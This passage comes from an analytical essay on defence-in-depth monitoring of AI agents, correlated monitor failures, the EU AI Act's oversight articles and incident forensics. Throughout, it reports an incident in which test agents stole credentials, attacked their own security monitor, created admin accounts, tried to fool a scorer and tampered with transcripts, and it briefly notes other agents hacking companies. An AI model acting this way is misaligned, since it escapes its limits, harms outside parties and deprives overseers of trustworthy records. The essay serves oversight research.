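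Nanda takes high reliability to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and no current line of research seems likely to achieve this for a system much more intelligent than people. The post makes an exception for breakthroughs by AI researchers, whose effects are hard to predict. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin says more bluntly that the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead". Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to understand models completely. This doesn't show that Amodei's more limited goal of detecting most problems is out of reach.

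Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy". Other layers could include reading the chain of thought, asking many copies of a model the same question to find inconsistencies, and editing a model's reasoning so that it concludes nobody is testing it. For systems that are dangerous but not yet far beyond human ability, Nanda would put chain-of-thought monitoring ahead of interpretability because monitoring is easier to get working. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also calls such monitoring "one important layer".

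### When a second monitor helps

The value of an extra layer depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose one monitor reads an agent's chain of thought, another reads its activations, and each misses 10% of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the actions. If both miss the same actions, the pair still misses 10% and the second monitor adds nothing.

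Most real pairs of monitors will fall somewhere in between. If each misses a fraction m and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the fraction that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both, per 1,000 harmful actions |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 (always coincide) | 100 |

Three independent monitors of this quality would miss one action in 1,000, which meets Nanda's 99.9% standard. But independence is hard to achieve in practice. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one judge, three other judges also became much less accurate. Monitors built from similar models are likely to miss the same things, and AISI notes that developers typically use one leading AI system to monitor another.

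In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and worried that this had given them too charitable a picture. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied in its analysis but could not rule this out.

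A probe uses different evidence from a text monitor, so it may fail in different cases. This is what Nanda means by calling interpretability a source of "de-correlated signal". It is a good reason to develop probes even if a text monitor is more accurate. Adding a weaker monitor that fails in different cases can improve detection more than adding a stronger one that repeats the first monitor's mistakes.

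Even monitors that use different evidence fail together if nobody turns them on. OpenAI left its chain-of-thought monitors, action reviewer and cybersecurity classifiers out of the same tests, so none of them provided any protection there. The company now calls for several overlapping, independent controls. It also warns that agents may attack the controls themselves, and on 19 July the agents obtained credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool.

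Extra layers can also interrupt more harmless runs. If two independent monitors each raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless runs, and either can stop a run, they will interrupt 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%, of harmless runs. A developer under pressure to finish an experiment may then be tempted to ignore the alarms.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

OpenAI chose which safeguards to apply to its tests, but for some uses of AI, European law will require developers to design transparency and control into the system. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limitations, known risks and human oversight arrangements. These requirements are much weaker than a requirement to explain the computation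 inside a neural network.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to notice when the system is malfunctioning, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, two qualified people generally must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

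Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI systems used for things like hiring, education, credit, policing and running critical infrastructure, and those that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the first group and August 2027 for the second, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

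The Act's design requirements apply mainly to finished systems, so they would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident even if they had been in force. A general-purpose language model is not automatically a high-risk system, and the Act largely excludes research and testing done before a system goes on the market. The harm came from a research model that OpenAI was testing and never planned to sell.

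The idea behind Article 14 still applies. A developer can build in a reliable way to stop a system without understanding what it computes, as with the removable modules in gradient routing. But the incident shows that a stop button alone is not enough. OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the related research models by 23 July, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

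Stopping the agents did not undo what they had done. Responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and Hugging Face had to replace stolen credentials. For an agent that acts on many computers, halting "in a safe state" has to include dealing with the accounts, programs and permissions it leaves behind. OpenAI is building tools that can halt every run of a particular test or type of agent, and is working on ending tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, both of which are easier to prepare in advance than to improvise during an attack.

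Giving people the power to intervene does not ensure that they will use it well. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them. One problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured this effect in 27 radiologists. They assessed scans alongside suggestions that they thought came from an AI system and that they were free to disregard. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% when the suggestion was correct to 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

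Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. In June, OpenAI's responders judged that the test could continue even though a machine had warned them, so they were not deferring to a machine. Rules about what to do under uncertainty, like OpenAI's new 30-minute limit, may therefore be more useful than just the power to stop a system. The evidence from radiology and government is also about people who review one decision at a time, which is easier than overseeing 1,200 agents.

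### Finding out what happened afterwards

Monitoring also matters after an incident, when people need to know what went wrong and who was responsible. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), published in November by two legal scholars, argues that AI systems that nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinise. It groups the Hugging Face attack with several similar incidents that year. Agents from Anthropic ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of another organisation's test environment and hacked several companies.

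The Hugging Face investigation supports their argument. Nobody can usefully punish an AI agent, so the people who built and ran it are held accountable, based on what they could have known and prevented. Server records can show that an agent stole a password, but investigators needed the agents' reasoning to establish that many had recognised the attack as out of bounds, and that they were trying to fool a scorer. The motive also affects the remedy. OpenAI is now training its models to report impossible tasks or stop safely, which would make less sense if the agents had attacked Hugging Face for some other reason.

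Even with readable reasoning, the evidence had gaps. Agents had tampered with parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed. All the cases they found were small tests, and the agents showed little interest in changing the record of their reasoning, but the reviewers could have missed subtler changes. The investigators had to rely on what the agents had already written and done because they could not question the research model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

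If future models write down less of their reasoning, investigators will have less evidence, and the law does little to preserve what remains. US state laws require AI developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence to keep, according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026). The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and providers to keep those records for at least six months, but the records need not include the model's reasoning.
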